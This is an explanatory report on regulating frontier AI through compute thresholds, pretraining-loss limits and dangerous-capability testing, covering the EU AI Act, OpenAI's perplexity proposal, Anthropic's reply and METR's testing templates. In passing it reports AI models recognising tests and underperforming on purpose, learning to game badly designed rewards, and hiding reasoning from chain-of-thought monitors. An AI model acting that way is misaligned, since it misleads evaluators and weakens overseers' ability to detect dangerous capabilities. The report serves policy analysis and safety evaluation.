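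A model trained only on protein or DNA sequences might help an expert design something dangerous even if it cannot write a sentence. Executive Order 14110 set a threshold of 10²³ operations for such models, which the group's cluster could reach in about a day and a half. EvolutionaryScale, an American company, said in 2024 that it had trained its protein model ESM3 with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, over ten times the threshold.

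Europe's general-purpose rules do not ordinarily cover a narrow model, however much compute is used to train it, and California's law applies only to models designed for general use. Since the order was revoked, none of the thresholds described here has covered narrow models. Heim and Koessler expect other regulation to deal with the dangerous ones. Controls on laboratories and DNA synthesis could do this, but relying on them means accepting that a general compute threshold does not address this danger.

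A developer cannot avoid a compute threshold by splitting a training run among several data centres, because it has to add up all the compute used for the model, wherever the chips are. It also cannot restart the count by calling the next stage of training a new model, because the European Commission treats everything a provider does after the main pretraining run as part of the same model.

Companies might be able to avoid a compute threshold by splitting the training between them. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and an unrelated company adds 2 × 10²⁴. The total is above the 10²⁵ threshold, but the first company stayed below it and the second used less than a third of the original compute. Distillation is another way to avoid a threshold, because a developer can leave out the compute used to train the teacher model. A company could train a very large model for its own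 use and release only a small student. California's law would cover the company because of the large model, even if that model was never released. An earlier version of New York's bill also covered the student if distilling it cost more than $5 million.

CERRE (2025), a European think tank on regulation, also objects that the AI Act's compute thresholds are a significant departure from technological neutrality. EU lawmakers first meant to regulate AI by its use, whatever the technology, and added the thresholds after systems such as ChatGPT appeared. The thresholds do depart from neutrality, and a new type of AI that needed little training compute could escape the rule entirely. But a general-purpose model has no particular use when its training begins, so a rule that applies at that stage has to be based on something else.

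### Whether to lower or raise the line

A fixed line also means something different each year. If efficiency improves 3× a year, a capability that cost 10²⁵ FLOP costs about 1.1 × 10²⁴ two years later:

10²⁵ / 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁴

The group's cluster could supply that much compute in 16 days. At the faster rate of 16× a year, the compute needed would fall to 3.9 × 10²² FLOP, below even the EU's threshold for general-purpose models. A regulator worried about one dangerous ability would therefore have to keep lowering the threshold.

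Meanwhile, the compute used for leading models has grown about 4× a year. A threshold meant to single out the most advanced models would have to rise at that rate, from 10²⁵ to 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in two years. By then, the thresholds needed for the two purposes would differ by a factor of more than 140.

Heim and Koessler accept better algorithms as a reason to lower the compute threshold. They also accept two reasons to raise it: evidence that models above it are harmless, and the growing number of small developers it would burden. They add that the right level depends on how many people want to misuse AI and how well society can withstand an attack.

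The wording of the AI Act favours raising the threshold. The law defines systemic-risk models by comparison with the most advanced models, and the Commission has said that this definition does not refer to a fixed level of capability. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported revising the threshold and giving developers a way to rebut the presumption. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to a change.

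Raising the threshold above 10²⁵ FLOP would keep the Commission's workload manageable, but it would also exempt models more capable than those that worried legislators in 2023. This would add little risk if tests show that models at 10²⁵ FLOP are harmless. If the tests show that the danger begins near that level, the Commission has reason to hire more staff to oversee the models above it instead of raising the threshold.

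The Commission could also supplement compute with other measures. One study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, proposes combining many benchmark results into a single measure of capability. Another proposes counting a model's users, as described in CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*. Both measures would catch some models that a compute threshold misses, but regulators cannot count a model's users before it exists.

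### How many models the thresholds will cover

By April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had been trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and two with more than 10²⁶. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how these numbers will grow.

| Threshold | Median forecast | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 165 models by the end of 2028 | 103 to 306 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 81 models by the end of 2028 | 45 to 148 |
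| A tenth of the largest run so far | 14 to 16 new models a year | 6 to 35 |

They first projected that total AI compute would grow about 4.1× a year. They then assumed that 40% of it would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. To divide this training compute among models of different sizes, they projected forward the pattern seen between 2017 and 2023. In 2023, for example, about 90% of training compute went into models within a factor of ten of the largest.

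Kumar and Manning set the growth rate partly by judgement, giving three times as much weight to another researcher's detailed forecast of 3.4× a year as to the historical trend of 6.3×. Their database contains only models that are notable for their cost, use, performance or influence, so the medians may be too low. On the other hand, the counts include models that nobody offers in Europe or the United States, and their forecast extends a pattern that ended before reasoning models. The forecast is more reliable for the direction of change than for the exact number.

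The threshold tied to the largest training run looks much more selective than it is because its count covers one year, while the other counts are cumulative. Fifteen models a year from 2025 to 2028 would add up to about 60. The advantage of this threshold is that it captures roughly the same number of new models each year, while the number newly exceeding a fixed threshold grows.

A threshold set at one tenth of the compute used in the largest training run to date would suit a regulator with a small staff who wants to examine the most advanced models. It would protect poorly against a particular danger, because one company could raise the threshold for everyone by training a much larger model. If the largest run used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10²⁵. If a company then trained a model with ten times as much compute, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10²⁶, and a newcomer could repeat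 the earlier record run without exceeding it. Developers would also need to know the size of their rivals' largest runs, which companies often keep secret.

### Regulating companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed applying the rules to whole companies rather than individual models. The companies could be chosen, for instance, by how much they spend on AI research and development. The regulator could then examine a company's security, internal use of AI and safety practices together, and would not have to decide where one model ends and the next begins.

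This would deal with several of the problems above. A large developer could not avoid the rules by splitting a run, distilling a model or moving compute from pretraining to reasoning, and it would be covered even if its model were small and efficient. The number of companies would also be far easier to manage than 165 models.

However, spending does not identify small actors well. The group could rent its chips for $6.5 million to $13 million and might have no revenue. A spending limit low enough to cover it would cover many ordinary companies. A company could also relabel its research or move it into a subsidiary, so the law would need rules for adding up the spending of related businesses.

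A threshold set in dollars would weaken even faster than one set in compute, because better algorithms get more out of the same compute and each dollar also buys more compute every year. The earlier New York bill had both kinds of threshold, at $100 million and 10²⁶ operations. At the same rental prices, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s would cost roughly $105 million to $210 million, so the two thresholds were close together.

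California's law combines a compute threshold with a revenue threshold. A developer has some duties if it trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and more if its revenue also exceeds $500 million. This spares a start-up that trains one large model from the full burden. But revenue matters only once a company crosses the compute threshold, so a rich company with a very capable model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would have no duties under the law. If meeting either condition were enough, the law would cover that company, but it would also need a test of AI spending to avoid regulating every large retailer and bank.

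## Using pretraining loss as a shared limit

A compute threshold weakens as training methods improve. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. These models are therefore below the American compute thresholds, although some advanced the state of the art.

A limit on pretraining loss would not weaken in this way. Loss measures how well a base model predicts text, and it falls whether the developer uses more chips or a better method. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed such a limit in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* on November 22, 2026. He wants developers to agree on a loss that none of their models will go below until people can better understand and monitor AI systems.

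### Pachocki's figures

For years OpenAI has measured the log-perplexity of its base models, which is another name for their average loss, on text that it keeps out of the training data. The text is a fixed snapshot of the company's own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Perplexity itself is easier to picture:

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

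GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, which is a perplexity of 2.69. On average, its predictions were as uncertain as a choice between 2.69 equally likely tokens. A recent model has a log-perplexity of about 0.76, which is a perplexity of 2.14. The typical probability assigned to the correct token rose from 37% to 47% between the two models.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
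|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 2.48 | GPT-4: useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | Solutions to long-standing mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Further abilities, as yet unknown |

These values aren't comparable with the loss of 1.92 predicted for the group with 2,000 chips, because that figure comes from an equation fitted to ordinary text, and code is much easier to predict.

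OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year. When it switched to a model at about 0.76, solutions began arriving one after another in a Slack thread, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Pachocki expects something similar in AI research, where simple ideas have often gone unnoticed for years. He thinks AI could start finding many of them "as soon as 2027". He also expects AI to help with monitoring, but probably not fast enough to keep up.

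This is his main reason for a limit, and it also explains why he chose loss. A benchmark covers only abilities that somebody thought to test, and the best models soon score near its maximum. Loss keeps falling as models improve, and researchers can measure it the same way whether people or AI systems did the research. A developer can also predict the loss of a planned model from smaller ones, so it would usually know before a large training run whether the model was likely to cross the limit.

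The proposal leaves out the most important details. Pachocki has set neither a first limit nor a date, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out. Without a value for the limit, no company can tell whether its next model would break the agreement. He gives one example of a milestone that would let companies go further, a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which are programs that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. But the proposal includes no test for whether that milestone has been met, so companies can't tell when they may go further.

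### The sudden fall in 2026

Two days after Pachocki's essay, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an analysis of his data, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). They plotted the log-perplexity of 13 OpenAI models against their release dates and fitted two straight lines, leaving OpenAI's newest internal model out of the fit. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. They also discuss what further data would help to explain the change.

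OpenAI would go from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months at the faster rate, or almost three years at the slower one. Developers negotiating a limit at 0.70 would want to know which rate to expect, because the rate determines how long they have to build better monitors.

There is little data for such a forecast. The second line covers less than ten months of releases, and the first line averages two very different periods. Log-perplexity fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then by less than 0.01 in the two years between GPT-4 and OpenAI's o3. Compared with those two years alone, the acceleration in 2026 would be much greater than sevenfold.

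gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers an ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Having fixed its problems, the company could then use the computing power it had accumulated for several larger runs in quick succession. gw does not claim that this is certainly true, but criticises METR for leaving it out of the analysis.

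OpenAI's own account is similar. In a footnote, Pachocki attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation. If that is right, loss may fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up its backlog of ideas and spare chips. The data show that loss can fall much faster than its recent history suggests, which is reason enough to build the monitors early, even though they don't show that AI has already begun to improve itself rapidly.

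### Whether the curve could be an artefact

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small. He also passes on a concern that the published figures may not correct for OpenAI's change of tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

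Suppose the old tokenizer splits a file into 1,000 tokens, and a model has an average loss of 0.91 per token, for a total loss of 910. A new tokenizer with longer tokens splits the same file into 900 tokens. A second model that uses it and predicts the file exactly as well also has a total loss of 910, but its average is 1.01. The second model looks worse because each of its tokens contains more text.

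If OpenAI did not correct for the change in tokenizer, the curve understates the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The decline before 2026 was then steeper than the curve shows, and the acceleration is smaller. But unless OpenAI has changed its tokenizer again, this cannot explain the drop since February, which appears when newer models are compared with each other.

Parts of the test set could also have leaked into the training data of later models, because engineers copy code from one project to another. Those models would then score well partly from memory. There is no evidence that this happened. OpenAI could address both concerns by publishing the loss per byte of text, which does not depend on the tokenizer, and by retesting all 13 models on a larger set of code written after the last of them was trained.

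### Capability gains that loss does not register

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

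His argument relies mostly on reinforcement learning, which can make a model far more capable without changing its pretraining loss. He compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which differ slightly from Epoch AI's own scores. The Chinese technology site IT之家 gives the figures in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
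|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.88 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was much more capable. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost the same loss, but their scores rise from 130 to 133 and then 140. Kaplan concludes that loss gives a lower bound on what a model can do but no upper bound.

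The table also gives a rough estimate of the margin a loss limit would need. GPT-4.5's log-perplexity is 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and its score is 10 points higher. At that rate, o3's 22-point lead over GPT-4o would correspond to a fall of about 0.06, so post-training would raise the score as much as the whole step from 0.76 to 0.70. This calculation uses only three models and assumes that OpenAI post-trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 equally well, so the true figure could be very different. Still, it suggests that a margin of 0.01 or 0.02 would be far too small.

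Pachocki lists this problem among the weaknesses of his own measure, according to Mint's *Explained*. Kaplan's figures rule out a limit on loss alone, but Pachocki proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". He has not said what those other measurements would be or what would happen if they conflicted with the loss.

The two also disagree about where new abilities come from. Pachocki thinks pretraining creates them and post-training mostly draws them out. If so, o3's abilities were already present in a base model much like GPT-4o's, and a limit on loss would at least restrict what later training has to work with. Pachocki may well be right, but that would not reassure anyone who has to defend against the finished model, because a regulator who looked only at loss would have seen almost no change between GPT-4 and o3.

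### What a limit would encourage developers to do

Kaplan also cites Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to manipulate it. OpenAI has had a strong incentive to minimize its loss, but a company under a limit would want its reported loss to stay high while its models kept improving.

It could, for example, leave the kind of text the test uses out of pretraining and add it back in post-training. It could also declare pretraining finished early and call the rest of training post-training. Pachocki himself notes that new methods can blur the line between the phases. A definition of pretraining that covered all training on large bodies of text would rule out the second method, but somebody would have to check the company's records to enforce it.

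Even an honest company would put more effort into reinforcement learning if the limit kept it from improving its base model. Kaplan thinks this could be less safe, because a model trained with badly designed rewards may learn to pursue a high score in ways its developers did not intend. A smaller base model with more reinforcement learning might therefore be harder to trust than a larger one with less.

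Anthropic has some evidence for this. On its automated test of misaligned behaviour, where a lower score is better, Haiku 5.5 scores 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scores 3.10, Opus 5.5 scores 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scores 2.67, in order of increasing pretraining scale. But Kaplan warns that models have also become more aware of being tested, so the larger models may score better partly because they are better at recognising a test. The evidence is also inconclusive because it covers only four models from one company, which may differ in more than size.

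But Kaplan also accepts that a stronger base model can do more of its reasoning internally, where a monitor can't read it. He adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what it writes in its reasoning when told to. These points give Pachocki's proposal some support that the capability scores do not. If the limit is meant to keep chain-of-thought monitoring effective, then the strength of the base model matters in its own right, and loss measures it more directly than a benchmark does.

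### Choosing a value when nobody can predict the abilities

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's chart. Pachocki likewise says it was not clear in advance that the new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics would appear where they did. OpenAI does not know which abilities will appear between 0.68 and 0.70, and it may not have tests for them.

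This rules out using loss as a capability threshold. An assessor learns very little from a log-perplexity of 0.72 about whether a model could help a novice in the laboratory. Even the past associations in Pachocki's list are loose. It connects 0.91 with GPT-4's reasoning, but o3, at 0.902, was far better at mathematics.

A limit based on ignorance assumes only that base models with a lower loss tend to have abilities nobody has seen before, and that developers should be able to monitor a model before they find out what those abilities are. On this reading, Yudkowsky's remark is an argument for a limit, but it doesn't help in choosing the number. Scher and colleagues had the same difficulty with their compute limit and chose a low value to be safe. An equally cautious loss limit would have to be higher than the loss of models that already exist, so companies would have to stop using those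 models unless the limit had an exception for them.

Equal reductions in loss may also bring unequal gains in ability. No model can go below a certain minimum loss, and nobody knows what that minimum is. Pachocki expects smaller improvements to bring larger gains in ability as models approach it. Suppose the minimum for OpenAI's test is 0.60. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 removed about half of the avoidable error, meaning the loss above that minimum, and a further fall of 0.08, to 0.68, would remove half of what was left. If the minimum is 0.40, that second fall would remove only 22% of what was left. Developers who agreed on a series of limits would have to set them closer together as loss fell, without knowing how much closer.

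### A common test set and an outside auditor

A shared limit also requires companies to measure loss on the same scale. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own data and in their own units, so Kaplan says only the shapes of the two curves can be compared. Microsoft's head of AI has also said scores from different companies are not directly comparable. Pachocki believes companies could find ways to compare their base models if they agreed to be open about them.

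In one possible arrangement, an outside auditor collects a large set of new, unpublished text, including code, scientific papers and ordinary prose in several languages. The auditor takes the set to each company and runs the base model on it there, so the weights never leave the company and its researchers never see the text. The auditor then divides the total loss by the number of bytes instead of tokens to remove the effect of the tokenizer.

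The auditor would need to replace the test set from time to time, in case part of it leaked. To keep the scale constant, they could run a few older models on both the old set and the new one. Open-weight ones would be convenient because anyone could repeat the measurement. Outsiders could also test a new open-weight model without the developer's help if the developer had published the base model and not only the post-trained version.

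This would solve the problem of units, but companies also train on different mixtures of data. The following figures are invented, and a lower loss means a stronger model.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per byte on code | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Loss per byte on biology papers | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Average with equal weights | 0.350 | 0.350 |
| Average with biology counted twice | 0.383 | 0.367 |

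With equal weights, the two models have the same average loss. If biology counts double and the limit is 0.375, only company B has crossed it. No measurement can determine the right weights, because they depend on which dangers people worry about most. Each company would know which weights suited it. A separate limit for each subject would avoid the averaging, but the companies would then have to agree on several values.

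The auditor would also need access to training plans and records. A limit should apply before a company trains a model that breaks it, so the auditor would have to check the company's forecast of the final loss and then test saved versions during training. Loss drops further at the end of a run, so a model just above the limit near the end could finish below it. Even with full access, the auditor would be measuring only the base model, so any capabilities that reinforcement learning added would need a different test.

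A less ambitious scheme could start sooner. Mowshowitz thinks companies' loss figures need not be comparable at first, because the most useful information is how loss changes from one model to the next within a company. Each company could promise not to lower its own loss by more than a stated amount. This needs no common test, but it would limit a trailing company to a weaker model than the leader already has, giving it little reason to sign.

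An agreement among the leading companies would not bind the group with 2,000 chips. The group is unlikely to reach the limit soon by training its own models, but it would keep catching up while the leaders waited. It could also cross the limit quickly if it stole a base model that was already close to it, so the companies would have to protect their weights for as long as the limit lasted.

### OpenAI's wider statement and Anthropic's alternative

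On November 30, OpenAI placed Pachocki's idea within a broader policy. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) becomes relative to people. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* summarises two principles: the limits should move as safety methods and people's own abilities improve, and developers should show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each limit.

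According to *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026), the first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, with perplexity and other evaluations as common benchmarks. Altman and Brockman say they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future, and they ask other developers to make the same commitment. They point out that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, which put it at a competitive disadvantage. Common standards would spread the burden of such pauses across developers.

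OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ. But unlike an IQ score, which places a person relative to other people, a log-perplexity of 0.70 does not indicate whether a model is above or below human ability at anything. If the limits are to be relative to people, the other evaluations will have to compare models with people.

Kaplan supports sharing data on loss and says he is eager to work on common measures, but he would not build the system around a single number. He proposes a capability score taken after post-training, direct tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors working inside the companies would check the results for models that outsiders cannot use. Kaplan also favours a delay before a company uses a new frontier model to help build the next one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, had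 proposed that the delay last a set number of days after training. In late November, Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by six weeks because of concerns about self-improvement.

These measures address the main weakness of loss because they apply to the model that people would use. They would have ranked o3 above GPT-4.5. But a capability score has the same problems as the benchmarks in it, which developers can train for and which soon become too easy for new models. A test of whether a model can evade its monitors may mislead if the model recognises the test. Kaplan also has not set a limit for any of his measures.

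The proposals also differ in when they can stop a project. Kaplan's capability score and evasion tests require a trained model, and the delay he favours begins only after training. By then, the weights exist and someone could steal them. A loss limit could stop a training run before it begins, because the company can forecast the loss. Developers could use both approaches. The loss forecast would determine whether a run may begin, and tests after post-training would determine what the company may do with the model. A company that passed the first check would still need to pass the second, because post-training could turn the same base model into a model like GPT-4o or one like o3.

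## Testing a model against a threshold

A loss forecast can help decide whether a training run may begin, but somebody still has to test the resulting model. Thorough tests take experts weeks, so a developer first has to decide which models need them and how often. The results need careful interpretation, because a model that fails a dangerous task in a test may still succeed at it later.

### Screening out weaker models

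METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template policy for developers whose models are well behind the best, begins with benchmarks that are cheap to run. A model can skip full testing only if it scores below the set limit on every benchmark and its developer has not trained it specially on chemical or biological data. Some of the benchmarks are general tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, and others relate to particular dangers.

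METR leaves the limits blank for each developer to fill in, but it gives reference scores. These are the ones for biology:

| Test | Human experts | OpenAI's o1 models | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA, multiple-choice questions about laboratory protocols | 79% | 73.1% (o1-preview) | 57.4% |
| BioLP-Bench, finding mistakes in laboratory protocols | 38.4% | 33% (o1) | 20% |

Suppose a developer sets its limits at 45% and 15%. A model that scores 40% and 12% passes the biology part of the screen, while one that scores 40% and 17% needs full testing.

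If test questions have leaked into the training data, the model's score will be too high, and the developer will waste some effort on a harmless model. A model can also score too low because it refused to answer or because the testers prompted it badly. This is more serious, since the developer would then skip the tests that might have revealed dangerous capabilities. METR therefore wants the limits set well below the scores of human experts and leading models. It also asks developers to forecast how much training compute would take their models over the limits, and to update an outside auditor every three to six months.

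The group with 2,000 chips would probably not qualify for the exemption. METR's example limits are below the capabilities of the best models of early 2024. Kimi K2.5 is far more capable than those models, and it was trained with slightly less compute than the group has. An inexperienced group might still train a model weak enough to qualify. If the group started from Kimi K2.5 instead, it would need full tests from the beginning.

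### How often to test

Under METR's template, a developer runs the full tests on its first model to exceed a limit. It repeats them for any model trained with at least four times the effective compute of the last one tested, and at least every six months, because post-training methods keep improving. Anthropic's earlier policy also used a fourfold rise in effective compute. If training compute grows 5× a year and efficiency 3×, effective compute grows 15×, and the two intervals are almost the same:

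log(4) / log(15) ≈ 0.51 years, or about six months

If efficiency improved 16× a year, which is Scher's median estimate, effective compute would quadruple in less than four months. It can quadruple in weeks within a single training run.

Estimates of efficiency gains differ so widely that a developer cannot measure its effective compute exactly. A fixed schedule avoids this problem. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it moved to Risk Reports every three to six months. If effective compute grows 15× a year, it roughly doubles in three months and nearly quadruples in six, so the new schedule requires reports about as often as the old trigger required tests. The old trigger handled sudden jumps better, because a model with ten times the effective compute of its predecessor would have needed new tests whatever the date. Scheduled reports cover such a model promptly only if the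 company also tests each new model before using it.

METR also wants developers to write a "safety case" before training a leading model further. This is a structured argument that the next step will not take the model past a threshold without the necessary safeguards. An outside organisation has to approve it, and the developer may not train beyond the point it covers. This is demanding if the next step is a fourfold increase, because Snell and colleagues could predict only one of the four abilities they tried to predict that far ahead.

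### Getting a model's best performance

A tester needs to know what a determined person could get the model to do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists full elicitation of a model's capabilities as a feature that companies' policies share. In its template, METR says elicitation should match the effort a malicious actor might make with access to the model's weights and code.

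Refusals are the simplest obstacle. A model that refuses a task fails it, but the tester doesn't learn whether the model could have done it. Developers should therefore test a version that doesn't refuse, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The o1 scores in METR's table come from versions with safeguards, so they may understate what those models could do.

Scale AI, an American data company, worked with the US government's testing centre on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale tested about 30 leading models. They typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best scored roughly 67%. Even when a model recognised that a question could have harmful uses, it usually answered.

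The tester then has to give the model the right tools and scaffolding, including setups in which several copies work together. METR recommends reading the transcripts for simple failures. If a model solves a problem but saves the answer in the wrong place, the tester should correct the mistake, because an attacker would quickly do the same. Fine-tuning the model on similar tasks may reveal further capabilities.

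The number of attempts also matters, because an attacker who can recognise a success can keep trying. A hacker can usually recognise one, but a novice in a laboratory may not be able to tell one good protocol from 29 bad ones, so the model's reliability matters more for the novice. One compromise is to ask the model each question many times and take its most common answer. The 73.1% score for o1-preview was calculated this way, from 32 answers to each question.

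A model may also recognise a test and underperform on purpose, and none of these methods can reliably rule that out.

Good elicitation often takes more time than testers have. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) note in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* that METR tested o1 before its release with far fewer resources than its own example protocol calls for. Test reports should therefore state how much effort the testers made, because a model's failure after two days of work is much weaker evidence that it lacks a capability than a failure after two months.

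### What repeated failures can rule out

Suppose a model has attempted a task 30 times, with the best tools and no refusals, and has failed every time. Its true success rate need not be zero. If the rate is p, the chance of 30 failures in a row is (1 − p)³⁰. The highest rate that the test leaves open at 95% confidence is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 9.5%

The developer can rule out a success rate above about 10%, but not one of 5% or 8%. The table gives the same calculation for longer tests. Its last column assumes that the true rate is as high as the test allows.

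| Failures in a row | Highest success rate not ruled out | Attempts for an even chance of one success |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 7 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 23 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 69 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 694 |

In the worst case, an attacker would need less than a quarter as many attempts as the tester made. To show that 1,000 attempts would probably fail, a tester would have to watch the model fail more than 4,000 times. Running that many tests is feasible for a short hacking puzzle that a program can mark, but not for a long written protocol that a virologist has to read.

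The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble what an attacker would do. If the model fails 30 times because the testers gave it a faulty tool, they will learn nothing more from another 3,000 attempts with the same tool. No number of attempts at one task can show what the model would do on a different one.

A developer can make a stronger case that a model lacks a dangerous ability by showing that it fails easier tasks. METR's template uses tasks that any model with the ability should be able to do, but that the model under test cannot do despite serious effort. The troubleshooting questions suggested earlier for the laboratory step are an example. A developer can also sometimes point to a stronger model that has already failed the tests.

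This method stops working as models improve, because they eventually pass all the easier tasks. The developer then has only weak evidence that the model has the ability, and no evidence that it doesn't. METR puts the burden of proof on the developer, which has to add the safeguards for the threshold or halt until it can. That may mean expensive safeguards for a harmless model, but the opposite rule would reward a developer for doing fewer tests.

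A model that passes the easier tasks may still be far from causing harm. CSIS recommends that testers also record which physical constraints and human tasks still stand in the way, and whether the same ability would help defenders.

### How weak tests delay a warning

Bova and colleagues modeled mathematically how long a developer might take to notice it has crossed a threshold. They place danger on a scale from 0 to 10 and assume it rises by one level with each step of AI progress. The developer's estimate of the danger is the highest level any of its tests has detected, so it can be too low but never too high. Each part of the scale has a test sensitivity, r, which is higher where the developer has more or better tests.

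If r is the same everywhere, the chance of having noticed the crossing depends on how far past the threshold the model is:

chance of detection = 1 − e^(−r × levels past the threshold)

Bova and colleagues compare two sets of tests, one four times as sensitive as the other. Their results correspond to values of 2 and 0.5 for r. When the model is one level past the threshold, the more sensitive tests have an 86% chance of having detected the crossing, and the less sensitive tests have a 39% chance. At two levels past, the chances are 98% and 63%.

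The threshold is set at level 5. In one scenario, testers run out of money or ideas, so sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6.

| | Average delay, if the tests detect the crossing | Chance of never detecting it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong tests at every level | 0.5 steps | Almost 0% |
| Weak tests at every level | 1.5 steps | Just under 10% |
| Strong tests, few above level 6 | Just under 0.5 steps | About 10% |
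| Weak tests, few above level 6 | 1.27 steps | 40% |

The delay in the last row is shorter than the 1.5 steps for weak tests at every level only because it excludes the 40% of cases in which the developer never notices the crossing. If the threshold lies in the range with few tests, even the developer with strong tests at lower levels can have a more than 80% chance of missing the crossing.

If one step took six months, the weak tests would detect the crossing after about nine months on average. Testing more often would not fix this delay by itself, because in the mathematical model a test that misses an ability once will miss it again. The developer learns more only from new tests or when the AI reaches levels that the existing tests cover.

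Bova and colleagues recommend that a developer with a limited budget start testing early and divide the money between tests at the threshold and tests of current abilities. A developer that tested only at the threshold would not see danger rising towards it, and might have no safeguards ready when a test showed that a model had reached it. If it tested only current abilities, it would keep falling behind as models improved. Starting late leaves less time and less information about which level of ability to test.

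Bova and colleagues acknowledge that their numbers are illustrative. They looked at published tests by METR and Apollo Research, another evaluation organisation, and could not work out a sensitivity for either set of tests. The mathematical model puts danger on a single scale, which real dangers do not fit, and leaves out the false alarms that real tests can give. It also assumes that people act on a warning, but Bova and colleagues point out that a company with a launch date may dismiss the first alarm as a mistake and spend its remaining time justifying that decision.

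### A trial with novices in a laboratory

The most direct way to test the laboratory step is to see whether a model helps novices working in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues did this in the summer of 2025 and published the results in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or both the internet and leading AI models. The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic material. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the investigators did not know who was in which group.

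Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance.

With so few successes, the trial cannot rule out a substantial effect either. A standard calculation gives a 95% interval of about −10 to +7 percentage points for the change in the completion rate. In the earlier invented example, a rise of 7 points would have meant 700 extra deaths a year, when society was willing to accept only one.

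The results for single tasks were slightly more favourable to AI. Participants who used it did better on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. In an analysis that combined the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval was 0.74 to 2.62, which ranges from a moderate hindrance to more than a doubling. They decided on this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison. The AI group also seemed to get further through the intermediate steps, so a modest benefit is plausible.

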